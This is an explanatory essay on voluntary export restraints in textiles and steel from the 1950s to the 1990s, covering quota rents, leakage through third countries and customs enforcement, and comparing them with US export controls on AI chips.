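# Voluntary export restraints as a precedent for negotiated limits on AI chip exports

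## What a voluntary export restraint is and how it compares with a chip export limit

A voluntary export restraint is a cap that an exporting country or industry places on its own shipments to a particular foreign market, usually because that market's government has threatened a tariff, quota or other penalty. From the 1950s to the 1990s, such caps governed much of the world's trade in textiles and steel, and a good part of the trade in television sets, shoes and cars. Kostecki's *Export-restraint Arrangements and Trade Liberalization* listed 137 in operation in 1986-87, excluding the main international textile agreement. With textiles included, export restraints covered at least a tenth of world trade.

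Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since 2023 governments have negotiated several limits on these chips and on the tools for making them. The older voluntary export restraints are therefore an obvious precedent to examine, though they are less similar to the chip limits than they first appear.

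### The restraint and its variants

Jones (1989), in *Voluntary Export Restraint*, a working paper for the US State Department, traces the practice to the early 1930s, when Belgium and France let exporters issue licences for goods under bilateral quotas. In late 1936 American and Japanese cotton producers made a "gentlemen's agreement", apparently with the consent of both governments. It capped Japanese exports of cotton goods to the United States at 155 million square yards in 1937 and 100 million in 1938.

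The fullest official description comes from Tsao (1982), in *Economic Effects of Export Restraints*, a study for the US International Trade Commission, the federal agency that investigates injury from imports. Tsao found no precise definition in use and set out four features instead:

- The exporting country imposes the limit, whereas an importing country imposes a tariff or an ordinary quota.
- The limit generally binds only certain countries. This departs from the most-favoured-nation principle of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed world trade from 1947, under which members must treat one another's goods alike.
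- The exporting country administers the limit, though the importing country may add a matching import quota as a check.
- The exporting country accepts the limit, as a rule, to forestall something more drastic.

The terms of a voluntary export restraint need not be in writing, and the public may never learn them in full. The restraint's ceiling is the quantity of exports it allows in a given period. The exporting government may issue an export certificate to show that a shipment counts against the ceiling, and the importer's customs service can demand this certificate at the border.

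Officials loosely used half a dozen names for these deals. The most clearly defined is the orderly marketing agreement, a written restraint that the US president negotiates under the Trade Act of 1974 after the Commission has found that imports are a substantial cause of serious injury, or the threat of it, to an American industry. "Voluntary restraint arrangement" is a broader term that includes deals with industries as well as governments. There were also agreements on minimum prices and "export forecasts", which were not binding but were meant to warn exporters that a surge would cause trouble. Formally, an exporting country could drop a voluntary export restraint at any time, while changing an orderly marketing agreement required both parties' consent. Kostecki, who worked at the GATT secretariat, considered this distinction mostly a legal technicality, since the two governments had usually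 negotiated the "unilateral" restraints as well.

The terms of the ceiling mattered more than the name of the deal. A fixed number of units leaves the importing country's own producers to absorb most of any swing in demand, whereas a ceiling set as a share of the market spreads that risk between domestic and foreign sellers. Most ceilings limited volume rather than value, so exporters could earn more within the limit by selling higher-priced units.

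### Why both sides accepted one

The "escape clause" in Article XIX of the GATT allowed a government to restrict imports to relieve a struggling industry. Most scholars read the clause as requiring action against all suppliers alike, and the importing country owed compensation, in the form of other trade concessions, to every exporter it hurt. If it raised a tariff or imposed a quota without compensating them, the exporters might retaliate. Under a negotiated restraint, as Tsao explains, the importing country owed no compensation and the exporting country had no right to retaliate. The importer could also single out the one or two suppliers that troubled it, and no legislature had to vote.

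The exporting country's reasons for agreeing are less obvious. It might expect a negotiated limit to be looser than the alternative and easier to adjust. It also keeps the extra money buyers pay when supply is limited, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose a country imports 100,000 bicycles a year at $200 each, a price that just covers the foreign makers' costs and a normal profit. Under threat of a tariff, the exporting country agrees to a ceiling of 80,000, and the resulting scarcity raises the price to $230. The extra $30 is the quota rent, the additional profit per unit that scarcity under a ceiling gives to whoever holds the right to sell. Over 80,000 bicycles, it comes to $2.4 million. The exporters' revenue falls from $20 million to $18.4 million, but their costs fall further, to $16 million, so they are $2.4 million better off. Buyers pay that sum through higher prices, and some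 no longer buy a bicycle. Domestic bicycle makers also gain because they can raise their prices. A $30 tariff would have produced the same price and the same imports, but the $2.4 million would have gone to the importing country's treasury.

The 15 percent price rise here is close to the trade-weighted average that Kostecki calculated for a sample of real restraints. Kostecki used that average to estimate the total quota rent at about $27 billion. The estimate is rough because it rests on gaps between domestic and foreign prices, which may partly reflect higher-quality goods.

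Exporters do not always keep the whole rent, either. Exporting governments usually gave quota rights to firms for free, often in proportion to past shipments, which favoured established companies over newcomers. A government that sold the rights by tender would have collected the rent itself. Dealers in the importing country could also take a share. Kostecki reports one estimate that American dealers took 60 percent of the windfall on Japanese cars in 1984-85. On that split, $18 of the $30 in the bicycle example would stay in the importing country.

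Jones argues that the threat was needed despite the attractive rent, because exporters who gained from restricting their own sales would have done so without any agreement. The argument has a gap, which Jones partly acknowledges by mentioning antitrust law. Competing firms may all profit from a joint cap and still be unable to organise one, because each does better by shipping more while the others hold back, and because the law may forbid the arrangement. A restraint backed by two governments solves both problems. *Effects of Protection in Developed Countries on Developing Countries' Exports of Manufactures* (Hughes and Krueger, 1984) reports that clothing and textile producers' associations in the main exporting developing countries preferred these restraints to tariffs or to quotas run by the importing country. This does not show that the producers preferred a restraint to free trade,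 and Jones thinks many poorer exporting countries lost on balance, even after counting the rent.

### How goods get round a ceiling

A ceiling covers certain goods from certain places. Leakage is all supply that reaches the restricted market without counting toward that ceiling, often by one of four routes.

| Route | In the bicycle example | Usual legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Transshipment | Bicycles travel through a third country, with papers that name it as their origin | Unlawful |
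| Third-country supply | Makers in a country outside the restraint sell more | Lawful |
| Product upgrading | Exporters fill the 80,000 places with better, dearer bicycles | Lawful, unless the ceiling has limits for each model |
| Production abroad | The exporters open a factory in a country without a ceiling, or in the importing country itself | Lawful |

Third countries can supply more to the restricted market without new factories. Hughes and Krueger describe how the restrained exporter diverts its goods to another market, and the firms that used to supply that market ship theirs to the restricted one. The protected industry then faces much the same competition as before, even though the exporter respects the ceiling and every document is truthful. Jones observes that a restraint therefore has to spread if it is to work for more than a short time, first to other supplying countries and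 then to finer categories of product.

Transshipment under false papers is evasion, so customs officers can seize the goods and prosecute the shipper. The other routes are legal avoidance, which a government can stop only by negotiating a wider restraint or writing a new law.

A simple ratio makes it possible to compare cases:

**Leakage rate = extra arrivals by other routes ÷ cut in direct shipments**

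In the bicycle example, the ceiling cuts direct shipments by 20,000. If arrivals by other routes rise by 5,000 as a result, the leakage rate is 25 percent. At a rate of zero, the market would receive 20,000 fewer bicycles, and at 100 percent it would receive as many as before.

The leakage rate has two problems. First, both of its terms depend on what would have happened without the restraint, which nobody observes. If the exporters would have shipped 110,000 bicycles in a growing market, the true cut is 30,000, and the same 5,000 extra arrivals are only 17 percent of it. Second, counting units misses product upgrading. If each of the 80,000 bicycles shipped under the ceiling is worth a tenth more to its rider than the old model, they are equivalent to 88,000 old ones, and the leakage rate, measured in old bicycles, rises from 25 percent to 65 percent. The choice of unit matters much more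 for chips, because one generation can do several times the work of the last.

### The legal position

For most of their history, these restraints were in what trade officials called a grey area. Article XI of the GATT barred quantitative limits on exports as well as imports, and Article XIII barred discriminatory ones, so nearly all of the restraints would have been illegal on a literal reading. But the country breaking the rules would have been the exporter, which Jones considered the victim. Hardly anyone had a reason to complain, because the importing country had asked for the restraint, the exporting country had agreed to it, and other countries were often gaining sales. There could be no ruling without a complaint, and the GATT's members never settled whether such restraints were legal in general, although a panel ruled against part of Japan's arrangement on memory chips in 1988.

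In 1994, governments agreed to a formal ban on voluntary export restraints, which Jones had thought virtually impossible in 1989. Under Article 11 of the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Safeguards*, a member "shall not seek, take or maintain" voluntary export restraints, orderly marketing arrangements or similar measures. The word "seek" extends the ban to importing governments that request restraints. Governments are also forbidden to encourage equivalent deals between private firms. Members had four years from the agreement's entry into force to phase out existing restraints, except that each importing member could keep one until the end of 1999. The European Communities used this exception for Japanese cars.

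The same agreement made lawful safeguards easier to use. If imports have risen in absolute terms and the importing country follows the rules, exporting countries may not retaliate for the first three years. A footnote lets the exporting country administer a lawful import quota if both sides agree. The agreement therefore bans exporter administration only when it is used to escape the safeguards rules.

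Article 11 does not fit chip controls well. Its examples of "similar measures" all protect a domestic industry, whereas a government that withholds chips from a foreign military is not shielding its own producers from imports. The article also does not apply to measures that members take under other parts of the GATT. The more relevant provisions are the GATT's older ban on export restrictions, in Article XI, and its separate exception for national security.

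### AI chips and the US controls

An AI chip is a processor that performs the enormous numbers of simple, parallel calculations needed to train a model on data and then run it. Most are graphics processing units, a type first developed for video games. Nvidia, an American company, is the leading designer, and its American rival AMD also sells AI chips. Both have their chips made by contract manufacturers, chiefly in Taiwan. The chips also need stacks of high-bandwidth memory, much of it from South Korea. Companies install the chips by the thousand in data centres, and customers in other countries can use them over a network, which is known as remote access.

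The United States limits this trade through export controls, which legally require exporters to get a government licence first. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues the licences. Before 2022 it had mostly targeted particular Chinese firms, such as the telecommunications company Huawei. On 7 October 2022 it issued a rule controlling whole classes of technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says the rule covers advanced computing chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputers. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* adds that the rule also restricted the help that American citizens and companies could give, and widened the "foreign direct product" rules. Those rules extend US control to goods that foreign factories make with American technology,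 so the United States can regulate a chip made in Taiwan.

These controls have mostly restricted chips by capability, not quantity. A chip above a set threshold needs a licence, but a seller may ship any number below it. Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that fell just under the threshold. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026), the bureau closed that gap in 2023 by taking account of a chip's total processing performance (TPP) and its performance density. TPP is based on the speed of the chip's operations and their bit length, and performance density relates TPP to the chip's size.

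In January 2026, the United States adopted a rule that is closer to a ceiling. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that it would refuse licences for certain chips to China and Macau, and introduced case-by-case review. One condition published in the Federal Register is that total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the volume shipped to customers in the United States. This limits quantity, but the limit rises and falls with American sales, and no Chinese official administers it.

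The controls also cover chips sent to countries other than China. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. Since 19 November, a new rule has also addressed the renting of computing power. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with computing power above a set threshold. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, the rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the bureau cites a risk of diversion. The law firm considers it contestable whether the bureau is right about the legality of earlier remote-access deals, so with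 chips even the boundary between legal avoidance and illegal evasion is in dispute.

When Japan capped its steel or car exports, the importing country's government wanted fewer shipments, and the sellers would have shipped more if left alone. With AI chips, the exporting country's government wants fewer shipments, and the destination usually wants more than it can get. This changes who has a reason to enforce a limit and who has a reason to evade it. A US chip limit is therefore an export control, not a voluntary export restraint, even when its terms are part of a bargain, as some are. For example, the Congressional Research Service reports that the United States has suspended until January 2027 a rule extending its controls to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, under an agreement reached in tariff negotiations with China.

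## Textile quotas and shipment through third countries, 1957 to 2004

The longest-running export restraints covered textiles. They began in 1957, when Japan limited its own cotton exports, and had grown into a worldwide system of quotas by the time they ended on 1 January 2005. Much of that growth came from governments adding limits to stop trade that bypassed earlier ones.

### Japan's restraint and the suppliers outside it

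In the early 1950s American mills faced rising imports of Japanese cotton blouses, velveteens and ginghams. They asked for import quotas, which was awkward for the US government because it had led the campaign against such quotas in the GATT and had backed Japan's entry. *The History and Current Status of the Multifiber Arrangement* (Taylor, Cook and Schill 1978) describes how Japan resolved the problem. Japan began restricting some cotton exports late in 1955, and the president then rejected the US Tariff Commission's recommended tariff change on velveteens. On 16 January 1957 Japan sent Washington the details of a five-year programme with a ceiling of 235 million square yards a year. The programme divided the ceiling into five product groups, and exports in each group could exceed its limit by at most 10 percent. The two governments reviewed the figures every year, but the 1961 ceiling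 was only 5 percent above the first.

Textile imports fell in 1957 and 1958, partly because of an American recession, then rose again as more came from other places. Taylor and colleagues' country figures begin in 1958, a year into the programme, so they show how trade shifted under the restraint but include no baseline from before it.

| US cotton textile imports, million square yards | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 |
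|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 309.0 | 301.5 | 273.3 |
| Hong Kong | 67.9 | 206.3 | 289.7 |
| All other suppliers | 114.6 | 211.8 | about 490 |
| Total | 491.5 | 719.6 | about 1,050 |

Japan's share of the trade fell from 63 percent to 26 percent in two years, and Hong Kong overtook it as the largest supplier. Portugal's shipments rose from 1.1 million square yards to 65.6 million, and Egypt's from 0.9 million to 54.9 million. This third-country supply was lawful. Hong Kong, then a British colony, had not agreed to limit its exports, and the United States failed to persuade it to adopt a programme like Japan's.

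Between 1958 and 1960 Japan's shipments fell by 36 million square yards, while everyone else's rose by about 600 million. That implies a leakage rate of nearly 1,700 percent, which is not a credible measure of the restraint's effect, because the American economy was recovering and new textile industries were looking for customers whatever Japan did. If Americans would have imported the same total in 1960 without the restraint, and Japan had kept its 1958 share, Japan would have shipped about 660 million square yards. By that measure, the restraint cut Japan's shipments by nearly 390 million square yards and other suppliers replaced all of it, a leakage rate of 100 percent. But that result follows automatically from assuming a fixed total. The leakage rate cannot be determined from these figures, but they show that total imports could double despite a ceiling on the dominant supplier.

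### From one country's cotton to most of the world's fibres

Approaching suppliers one at a time had not worked, so the United States sought an agreement that would cover them all. The Short-Term Arrangement on cotton textiles ran for a year from 1 October 1961, and the governments that joined it accounted for over 90 percent of the non-communist world's cotton textile trade. An importing country whose market was suffering "disruption" could ask an exporter to limit its shipments of particular products, though not to below their level in the year to June 1961. The threat behind Japan's earlier restraint had been political, but the arrangement's written rules allowed an importing country to impose the limit itself after 30 days if the exporter refused.

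The Long-Term Arrangement, which covered only cotton, followed in October 1962 and lasted, with extensions, until the end of 1973. Over the 1960s American imports of cotton textiles almost doubled, while imports of man-made fibre textiles rose more than tenfold. Polyester and acrylic were becoming popular anyway, so the restraint does not explain the whole difference, but Taylor and colleagues think it gave exporters a reason to switch from cotton.

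Japan agreed in October 1971 to limit its exports of wool and man-made fibres too, but only after President Nixon had imposed a 10 percent surcharge on imports and threatened to restrict textiles under the Trading with the Enemy Act. Other Asian suppliers signed similar agreements. According to *U.S. Textile Policy and the Textile Lobby* (Anderson 2012), a State Department paper written in March 1986, American imports from these suppliers then dropped sharply, Asian exports to Europe surged, and European governments became more willing to join a wider agreement.

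The Multi-Fibre Arrangement took effect on 1 January 1974 and covered cotton, wool and man-made fibres. Under it, importing and exporting countries negotiated bilateral ceilings that were normally supposed to grow by 6 percent a year. An importing country could still act alone if talks failed. Exporting countries accepted the bargain partly because it seemed to assure them of a market and to make less predictable restrictions unlikely, according to *The Multifiber Arrangement, 1980-84* (Sweet, Cook and colleagues, 1985).

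The Multifibre Arrangement did not at first cover silk, linen or ramie, a plant fibre grown mainly in China. American mills hardly used these fibres, and ramie had been too coarse for most clothing until processing improved. In 1984 Hong Kong shipped almost 5 million dozen sweaters to the United States, nearly double its quota, and 48 percent of them were made of fibres outside the arrangement. The next version, in force from 1986, covered virtually all natural and synthetic fibres. *Textile Trade* (1996), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted 884 American quotas on 44 countries in May 1996.

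### How a shipment counted against the ceiling

By the 1980s the exporting and importing governments both counted shipments, which had not been part of Japan's original programme. A shipment of trousers from a country under quota typically went through five steps.

1. The two governments agreed a ceiling for each product category and year. To add up unlike goods they used a common unit, the square yard equivalent, in which a dozen woven shirts counted as 24.
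2. The exporting government divided the ceiling among its firms.
3. A firm with an American order applied for an export licence and named the quota it would use. The government deducted the quantity.
4. The exporting government issued an export visa, the textile trade's form of export certificate.
5. US customs checked the papers on arrival and charged the goods to the exporting country's ceiling. Once the ceiling was full, customs generally held further shipments in bonded warehouses until the next year.

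To counter forged visas, Taiwan sent the details of every visa it issued to US customs by satellite, so that officers could check a shipment before it landed. Anderson reports that this apparently reduced fraudulent shipments from Taiwan.

The ceilings were also less strict than they appeared. Exporting countries could, within limits, move unused quota between categories, carry it over from the previous year or borrow from the next. China used this flexibility in 1983 to exceed its original quotas in 16 categories, by 531,000 dozen garments and 175,000 dozen gloves. The rules allowed this, and it helps to explain why shipments from the four largest suppliers (China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan) rose by 25 percent that year under supposedly tighter agreements.

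The second and third steps are easiest to see in Hong Kong, because firms there could trade their quotas. Morkre (1984), in *Import Quotas on Textiles*, a staff study for the US Federal Trade Commission, used the prices from that trade to work out what the restraint was worth. Hong Kong's government gave out quota for free, mainly on the basis of past shipments, and 3,541 firms held some in 1980. A firm's quota was an entry in the government's records, not a paper certificate. The firm could use it, transfer it permanently, or sell the right to export for one year while keeping its claim to an allocation the next year.

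Firms registered 12,103 temporary quota transfers in 1979, or about 46 each working day. These transfers covered 39 percent of the annual limit for women's and girls' cotton trousers. Middlemen arranged deals, and buyers placed newspaper advertisements that often gave just a surname and a telephone number.

Morkre reasoned that a firm would pay for quota only up to the difference between what an American importer would pay for a garment and what it cost to make. Competition should push the quota price up to that difference, so the quota price measures the quota rent on each garment.

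| Hong Kong garment, 1980 | Price paid by US importer | Quota price included in it | Quota share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wool sweater | $7.22 | $3.34 | 46% |
| Cotton trousers | $5.26 | $1.73 | 33% |
| Men's woven cotton shirt | $3.66 | $0.42 | 11% |
| Women's woven cotton blouse | $3.44 | $0.06 | 2% |

Across nine product groups, the rent was $218 million, or 23 percent of what importers paid. Price records were missing for some months, and different ways of estimating the missing prices gave totals from $179 million to $254 million. Even so, this is firmer evidence of quota rent than the price gaps behind Kostecki's estimate. Quota prices also varied widely within the year, with the right to export a dozen pairs of cotton trousers ranging from $10 to $50 in 1980.

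Quota rights cost the same for a cheap garment as for an expensive one in the same category. Morkre therefore expected a shift toward more expensive garments but could not estimate its size.

### False origins and the 1984 rules

Having to pay for quota also gave exporters a reason to evade the limits. At 1980 prices, an exporter who could pass off a Hong Kong wool sweater as the product of a country with spare quota would save up to $3.34 on a garment that cost less than $4 to make. The incentive was even stronger when a ceiling was full, because exporters could not legally buy quota at any price.

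GAO's *International Trade* (2004) explains that quota evaders usually shipped goods from a country with a tight quota, such as China, India or Pakistan, through one with a generous quota or none. The offence was the false statement of origin, which led customs to count the goods against the wrong quota or none.

Other frauds did not involve a false country of origin. Some importers declared sweaters made mainly of cotton as mostly linen or ramie. Others abused the American "in-bond" system, which lets foreign cargo travel through the United States before it formally enters the market or is exported. In a case customs investigated in 2003, an importer filed papers showing that textiles had gone on to Mexico, but the trucks had turned round before the border and the goods had been sold in the United States.

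Finishing goods in a second country was harder to deal with than shipping them under false papers, because the paperwork could be accurate. According to Sweet and colleagues, about 80 percent of Hong Kong's knitwear reportedly began as panels knitted in southern China. Workers in Hong Kong sewed the panels together, and under American practice at the time the sweaters often counted against Hong Kong's sweater quota, which was much larger than China's.

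In May 1984 President Reagan ordered new origin rules to stop exporters from avoiding textile quotas by routing goods through third countries. The customs service published the rules that August and made them final in March 1985. They assigned a garment to the country where it had last undergone a substantial transformation through substantial manufacturing or processing. Sewing ready-shaped panels together no longer qualified, so sweaters assembled elsewhere from Chinese panels now counted against China's quota. American retailers, who had already placed their Christmas orders, failed to overturn the rules in court but won a delay through political pressure.

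The rules closed the route, but Hong Kong's producers adapted within about a year. They bought automatic knitting machines and made the panels themselves, as the rules required, but this did not help American mills. They also moved further into uncovered fibres such as ramie and linen. Between 1984 and 1985, Hong Kong's exports to the United States of clothing in covered fibres rose by 1.3 percent, while those in uncovered fibres more than doubled. Anderson quotes a Hong Kong official, possibly secondhand, as saying that "the only country that benefitted from the rule of origin was Japan", which had sold the machines.

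### What customs found

Official estimates of the total fraud are scarce and weak. In the mid-1980s the customs service estimated that about $450 million of textiles and clothing had been imported in violation of the agreements. Anderson reports the figure without saying how it was calculated, and it covers all countries, so it is not an estimate for China. If it refers to a single year, it was under 3 percent of textile imports, since the textile trade deficit alone exceeded $16 billion in 1984. Two decades later, GAO found that customs still had no reliable estimate of annual illegal transshipment.

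Seizures were far smaller. A special customs operation, Tripwire, seized $40 million worth of textiles between January 1981 and September 1984, for offences including misclassification and counterfeiting as well as false declarations of origin. Three-quarters of that total came in the last twelve months, which could mean more fraud, more effort by customs, or both.

Inspecting shipments at the port rarely showed where clothes were made, because a shirt sewn in China looks much like one sewn in Macau. Proving origin usually means going through the factory's production records. Customs therefore sent teams to the suspected transit countries to check whether the factories named on the papers could have made the goods. A locked building or a workshop without the right machines would expose a false claim. Between 2000 and 2003, the teams made 42 trips to 22 countries and territories and visited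 about 1,700 factories.

About half of those factories had what customs called serious problems. Customs had picked them because it already suspected them, so the rate is weak evidence about factories in general. The category also included factories that had closed for good or refused to let the team in, as well as those with evidence of transshipment. *Customs Enforcement Set to Heat Up in '04*, in California Apparel News, describes a November 2003 visit to Hong Kong in which more than half of 207 factories were closed or refused entry, and six, or 3 percent, showed evidence of illegal transshipment. The true share lies somewhere between those figures, because a factory that refuses entry may be hiding something, and a closed one cannot have made the shirts that still arrive under its name.

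The visits mattered mainly because port officers used what was learned from them to decide which shipments to stop. In 2002 customs flagged 2,482 textile shipments out of more than 3 million, or less than a tenth of one percent, and managed to review 77 percent of those. It refused entry to about 24 percent of the shipments it reviewed (roughly 460), imposed penalties on 2 percent and seized 1 percent (about 20). It preferred refusal because seizure required more evidence. Targeting evidently worked better than random selection would have, but customs reviewed too few shipments to know how much it was missing.

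Customs could also charge mislabelled goods to the quota of the country that had made them. The clearest example comes from just after the general quota system ended. *Safeguards on Textile and Apparel Imports from China* (Vivian Jones, 2006) explains that the United States and China agreed in November 2005 to limit 34 Chinese textile and clothing products until 2008, and that some American producers soon alleged that Chinese goods were arriving through Indonesia. Textile World's *Customs Finds Illegal Chinese Apparel Shipments* (2008) reports that customs identified more than 1,000 containers from 2006 and 2007 with false origins. They held over 4 million dozen garments, which customs announced it would deduct from China's quotas.

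Deducting smuggled goods from China's quota does more than a fine to restore the ceiling, because each smuggled dozen reduces lawful shipments by a dozen. It also leaves less quota for Chinese exporters who obeyed the rules, which gives their government a reason to police the others. But it works only on goods that customs has already traced.

### Reading evasion from trade statistics

Because inspectors check so few shipments, investigators also look for evasion in the trade figures. Both the exporting and the importing country record most international shipments. When the two records disagree, somebody may have lied about what the goods were or where they came from.

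In a hypothetical case, China records exports of 10 million shirts to a neighbouring country, which records only 6 million arriving. In the same year, the United States records 9 million shirts from the neighbour, whose factories can sew only 5 million. Both gaps are 4 million, and the obvious explanation is that 4 million Chinese shirts went to the United States with new labels.

The gap could have other explanations. The neighbour's customs service may leave out goods that only pass through its port. Shirts shipped in December may arrive in January and be counted in the next year's figures. The two countries may classify a garment differently. If the comparison is by value, import figures often include freight and insurance that export figures leave out. Estimates of factory capacity can miss small workshops. Even if 4 million Chinese shirts did reach the United States, the figures do not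 show who changed the labels, or whether the 4 million missing from one record are the same shirts as the surplus in the other. The method can also miss smuggling, since a smuggler who files consistent papers in every country leaves no gap.

The United States recorded 309 million square yards of cotton textiles from Japan in 1958, nearly a third more than the 235 million allowed under Japan's export restraint. Without the export licences, this gap is not evidence of cheating, because the two countries may have counted differently. The American series included everything made chiefly of cotton and converted garments into yards of cloth, while Japan's programme may have used other categories or another conversion method.

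US customs used trade figures to decide where to investigate. Its analysts watched for surges in imports of restrained products from countries without quotas, much as American officials now watch parts of Southeast Asia for diverted AI chips. In November 2003, for example, China, India and Indonesia had each filled at least 80 percent of their quotas for knitted shirts and blouses, so customs had reason to monitor imports of the same garments from neighbouring countries. Customs officials visited Vietnam partly because its trade figures looked odd during a period when it could ship to the United States without a quota.

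A stronger test is to compare garments whose quotas were full with similar garments whose quotas were not. If mislabelling to escape quotas causes the gaps, they should be larger for the first group and should shrink when the quotas end. Slow shipping and poor record-keeping would affect both groups alike. The abolition of quotas in January 2005 was an imperfect test because the United States had already begun putting temporary quotas on some Chinese garments, and the November agreement extended the limits to more. American tariffs on some clothing also still ran as high as 33 percent, while certain trade partners paid nothing, so an exporter could have a good reason to lie about origin even where no quota remained.

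## Steel with and without border enforcement, 1969 to 1992

By the 1980s American customs officers could turn away shirts that arrived without a textile visa. They had no comparable power over steel until late 1982, although foreign steelmakers had been promising to limit their exports since 1969. Under a second steel programme, customs required export certificates. Comparing the two programmes gives only a rough idea of what border enforcement adds, because the suppliers, the products and the value of the dollar all changed between them.

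### Promises by letter

The United States imported little steel before a 1959 strike at its own mills. *The Future of the Steel Voluntary Restraint Agreements* (Daniel and Ross 1989) reports that by 1968 imports had reached 18 million tons (short tons of 2,000 pounds, here and below), or 16.7 percent of the market. A Senate bill would have cut that share to 9.6 percent. Japan and West Germany offered to limit their exports if Congress shelved the bill.

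In *Consumers Union of U.S., Inc. v. Henry A. Kissinger*, the appeal court's ruling on the programme, Judge McGowan (1974) explains why the restraint was so informal. The executive branch feared that import quotas would bring retaliation and be hard to end. It also decided against agreements with other governments, because these would have caused those governments political trouble. State Department officials therefore negotiated with the foreign producers' trade associations, which sent the Secretary of State letters in December 1968 stating how much steel they intended to ship.

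Japanese and European Community producers each set a ceiling of 5.75 million tons for 1969, down from shipments of 7.3 million and 7.1 million tons, respectively, the year before. The ceilings could grow by 5 percent a year through 1971, and renewed letters extended the arrangement through 1974.

The associations divided up the quotas and policed their own members. A 1974 GAO review found that the US government had no authority to enforce the limits and spent little on monitoring them, with identifiable costs of about $24,000 a year for steel, compared with $469,000 for textiles.

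| Million tons | Ceiling for covered producers | Imports from them | Imports as share of ceiling | Imports from everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 11.50 | 11.45 | 99.6% | 2.58 |
| 1970 | 12.08 | 10.51 | 87.0% | 2.86 |
| 1971 | 12.68 | 14.06 | 110.9% | 4.24 |
| 1972 | 14.51 | 14.22 | 98.0% | 3.46 |
| 1973 | 14.75 | 12.15 | 82.3% | 3.00 |
| 1974 | 15.12 | 12.58 | 83.2% | 3.39 |

These figures come from Tsao and include British steel under "everyone else" until 1972. They don't show that Japan exceeded its ceiling by 8.7 percent in the first year, while the Europeans stayed well under theirs. American officials asked for consultations, and the Japanese producers agreed to subtract the excess from their 1970 quota.

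It is not clear that they did. If they had to deduct the full half-million tons shown in American statistics, their 1970 allowance fell to about 5.5 million tons, but they shipped 5.9 million. The two sides may have counted differently, since Japan and the Community both held that the limits did not cover fabricated structural steel and cold bars.

### The overshipment of 1971

In 1971 the Japanese exceeded their ceiling by 9 percent and the Europeans exceeded theirs by 13 percent. Tsao gives two reasons. First, the covered producers had more spare capacity that year than in any other year of the programme, and too few buyers elsewhere. Second, on 15 August President Nixon imposed the 10 percent import surcharge that also put pressure on Japan over textiles. The steelmakers had restrained their exports to avoid new American barriers, and they no longer felt bound once they faced one anyway.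 The Treasury exempted cotton textiles from the surcharge, supposedly because the textile quotas already served the same purpose.

The timing suggests that spare capacity was the larger cause of the excess imports. GAO reports that by October importers had brought in 15.4 million tons, the amount expected for the whole year. Full-year imports were 18.3 million tons, and at an even pace they would have passed 15.4 million in early November. So imports did not surge late in the year, and steel ordered after mid-August would have taken time to make and ship.

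The surcharge may have mattered more for what happened afterwards. McGowan mentions that overshipments in 1969 and 1972 were deducted from the next year's quota, but mentions no deduction for the 1971 overshipment, which was the largest. The first letters had also expired by then, and the producers did not send new ones until May 1972.

Only half of the 1971 excess came from producers who had agreed to limit their exports. They shipped 1.4 million tons above their ceiling, and suppliers outside the agreement shipped 1.4 million tons more than the 2.8 million the programme's planners assumed. The largest of these outside suppliers were Britain, with 1.36 million tons, and Canada, with 1.27 million. British producers joined the restraint in 1972, but Canadian producers did not.

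### Fewer tons, the same money

The first letters limited only total weight, which left room for exporters to shift to higher-value products. The Japanese exporters' association had promised to "try not to change greatly the product mix", but Tsao found a marked shift towards stainless and alloy tool steel. Between 1968 and 1970 the covered producers' shipments fell by 27 percent, from 14.4 million to 10.5 million tons, while their total value stayed at $1.51 billion. The average value per ton therefore rose by 37 percent, from $105 to $144.

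General steel prices rose by about 15 percent over those two years, which leaves an increase of nearly 20 percent to explain. Product upgrading probably explains less of that remainder than Tsao suggests. Japanese industry representatives told GAO that their mills had undercut American prices by 20 to 25 percent before the restraint. Under the restraint, the mills stopped competing with one another and the discount shrank to 10 percent. That change alone would have raised the price of the same Japanese steel by 12.5 to 20 percent relative to American steel. Part of the extra value per ton was therefore quota rent on unchanged products.

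American negotiators still considered the upgrading serious enough to act on. The 1972 letters set separate tonnages for stainless, tool and other alloy steels, including 72,463 metric tons of stainless for Japan and 16,873 for the Europeans and British together. The letters also added the two disputed products and halved the annual growth of the ceilings to 2.5 percent. In *Statement About Voluntary Restraints by Foreign Steel Producers To Limit Exports*, Nixon presented the result as the end of more than a year of discussions. But according to the court, every group of producers exceeded its total or one of its product limits in 1972.

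### Estimates of the effect on imports

Tsao sets a new estimate of the restraint's effect beside earlier ones by Jondrow and Takacs.

| Estimated cut in total steel imports, million tons | 1969 | 1970 | 1971 | 1972 | 1973 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsao | 2.85 | 4.39 | 5.24 | 1.51 | 0.98 | 4.07 |
| Jondrow | 3.30 | 4.10 | 9.20 | 10.20 | 7.20 | no estimate |
| Takacs | 5.81 | 7.96 | 10.91 | 8.44 | 7.74 | 12.92 |

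A fourth economist, MacPhee, used a simpler method to estimate that the restraint cut steel imports by 4.8 million tons in 1969. MacPhee multiplied the American economy's growth that year by the usual response of steel imports to growth, and attributed the whole shortfall from that trend to the restraint.

Jondrow's model assumes that the limits applied to every exporting country, so no outside supplier could fill the gap. That assumption would raise the estimate, but it cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Takacs and Tsao both let outside suppliers respond, and Takacs got the largest numbers of all. Takacs also estimates that the restraint raised American steel prices by an average of $31 a ton, while Tsao estimates $8.

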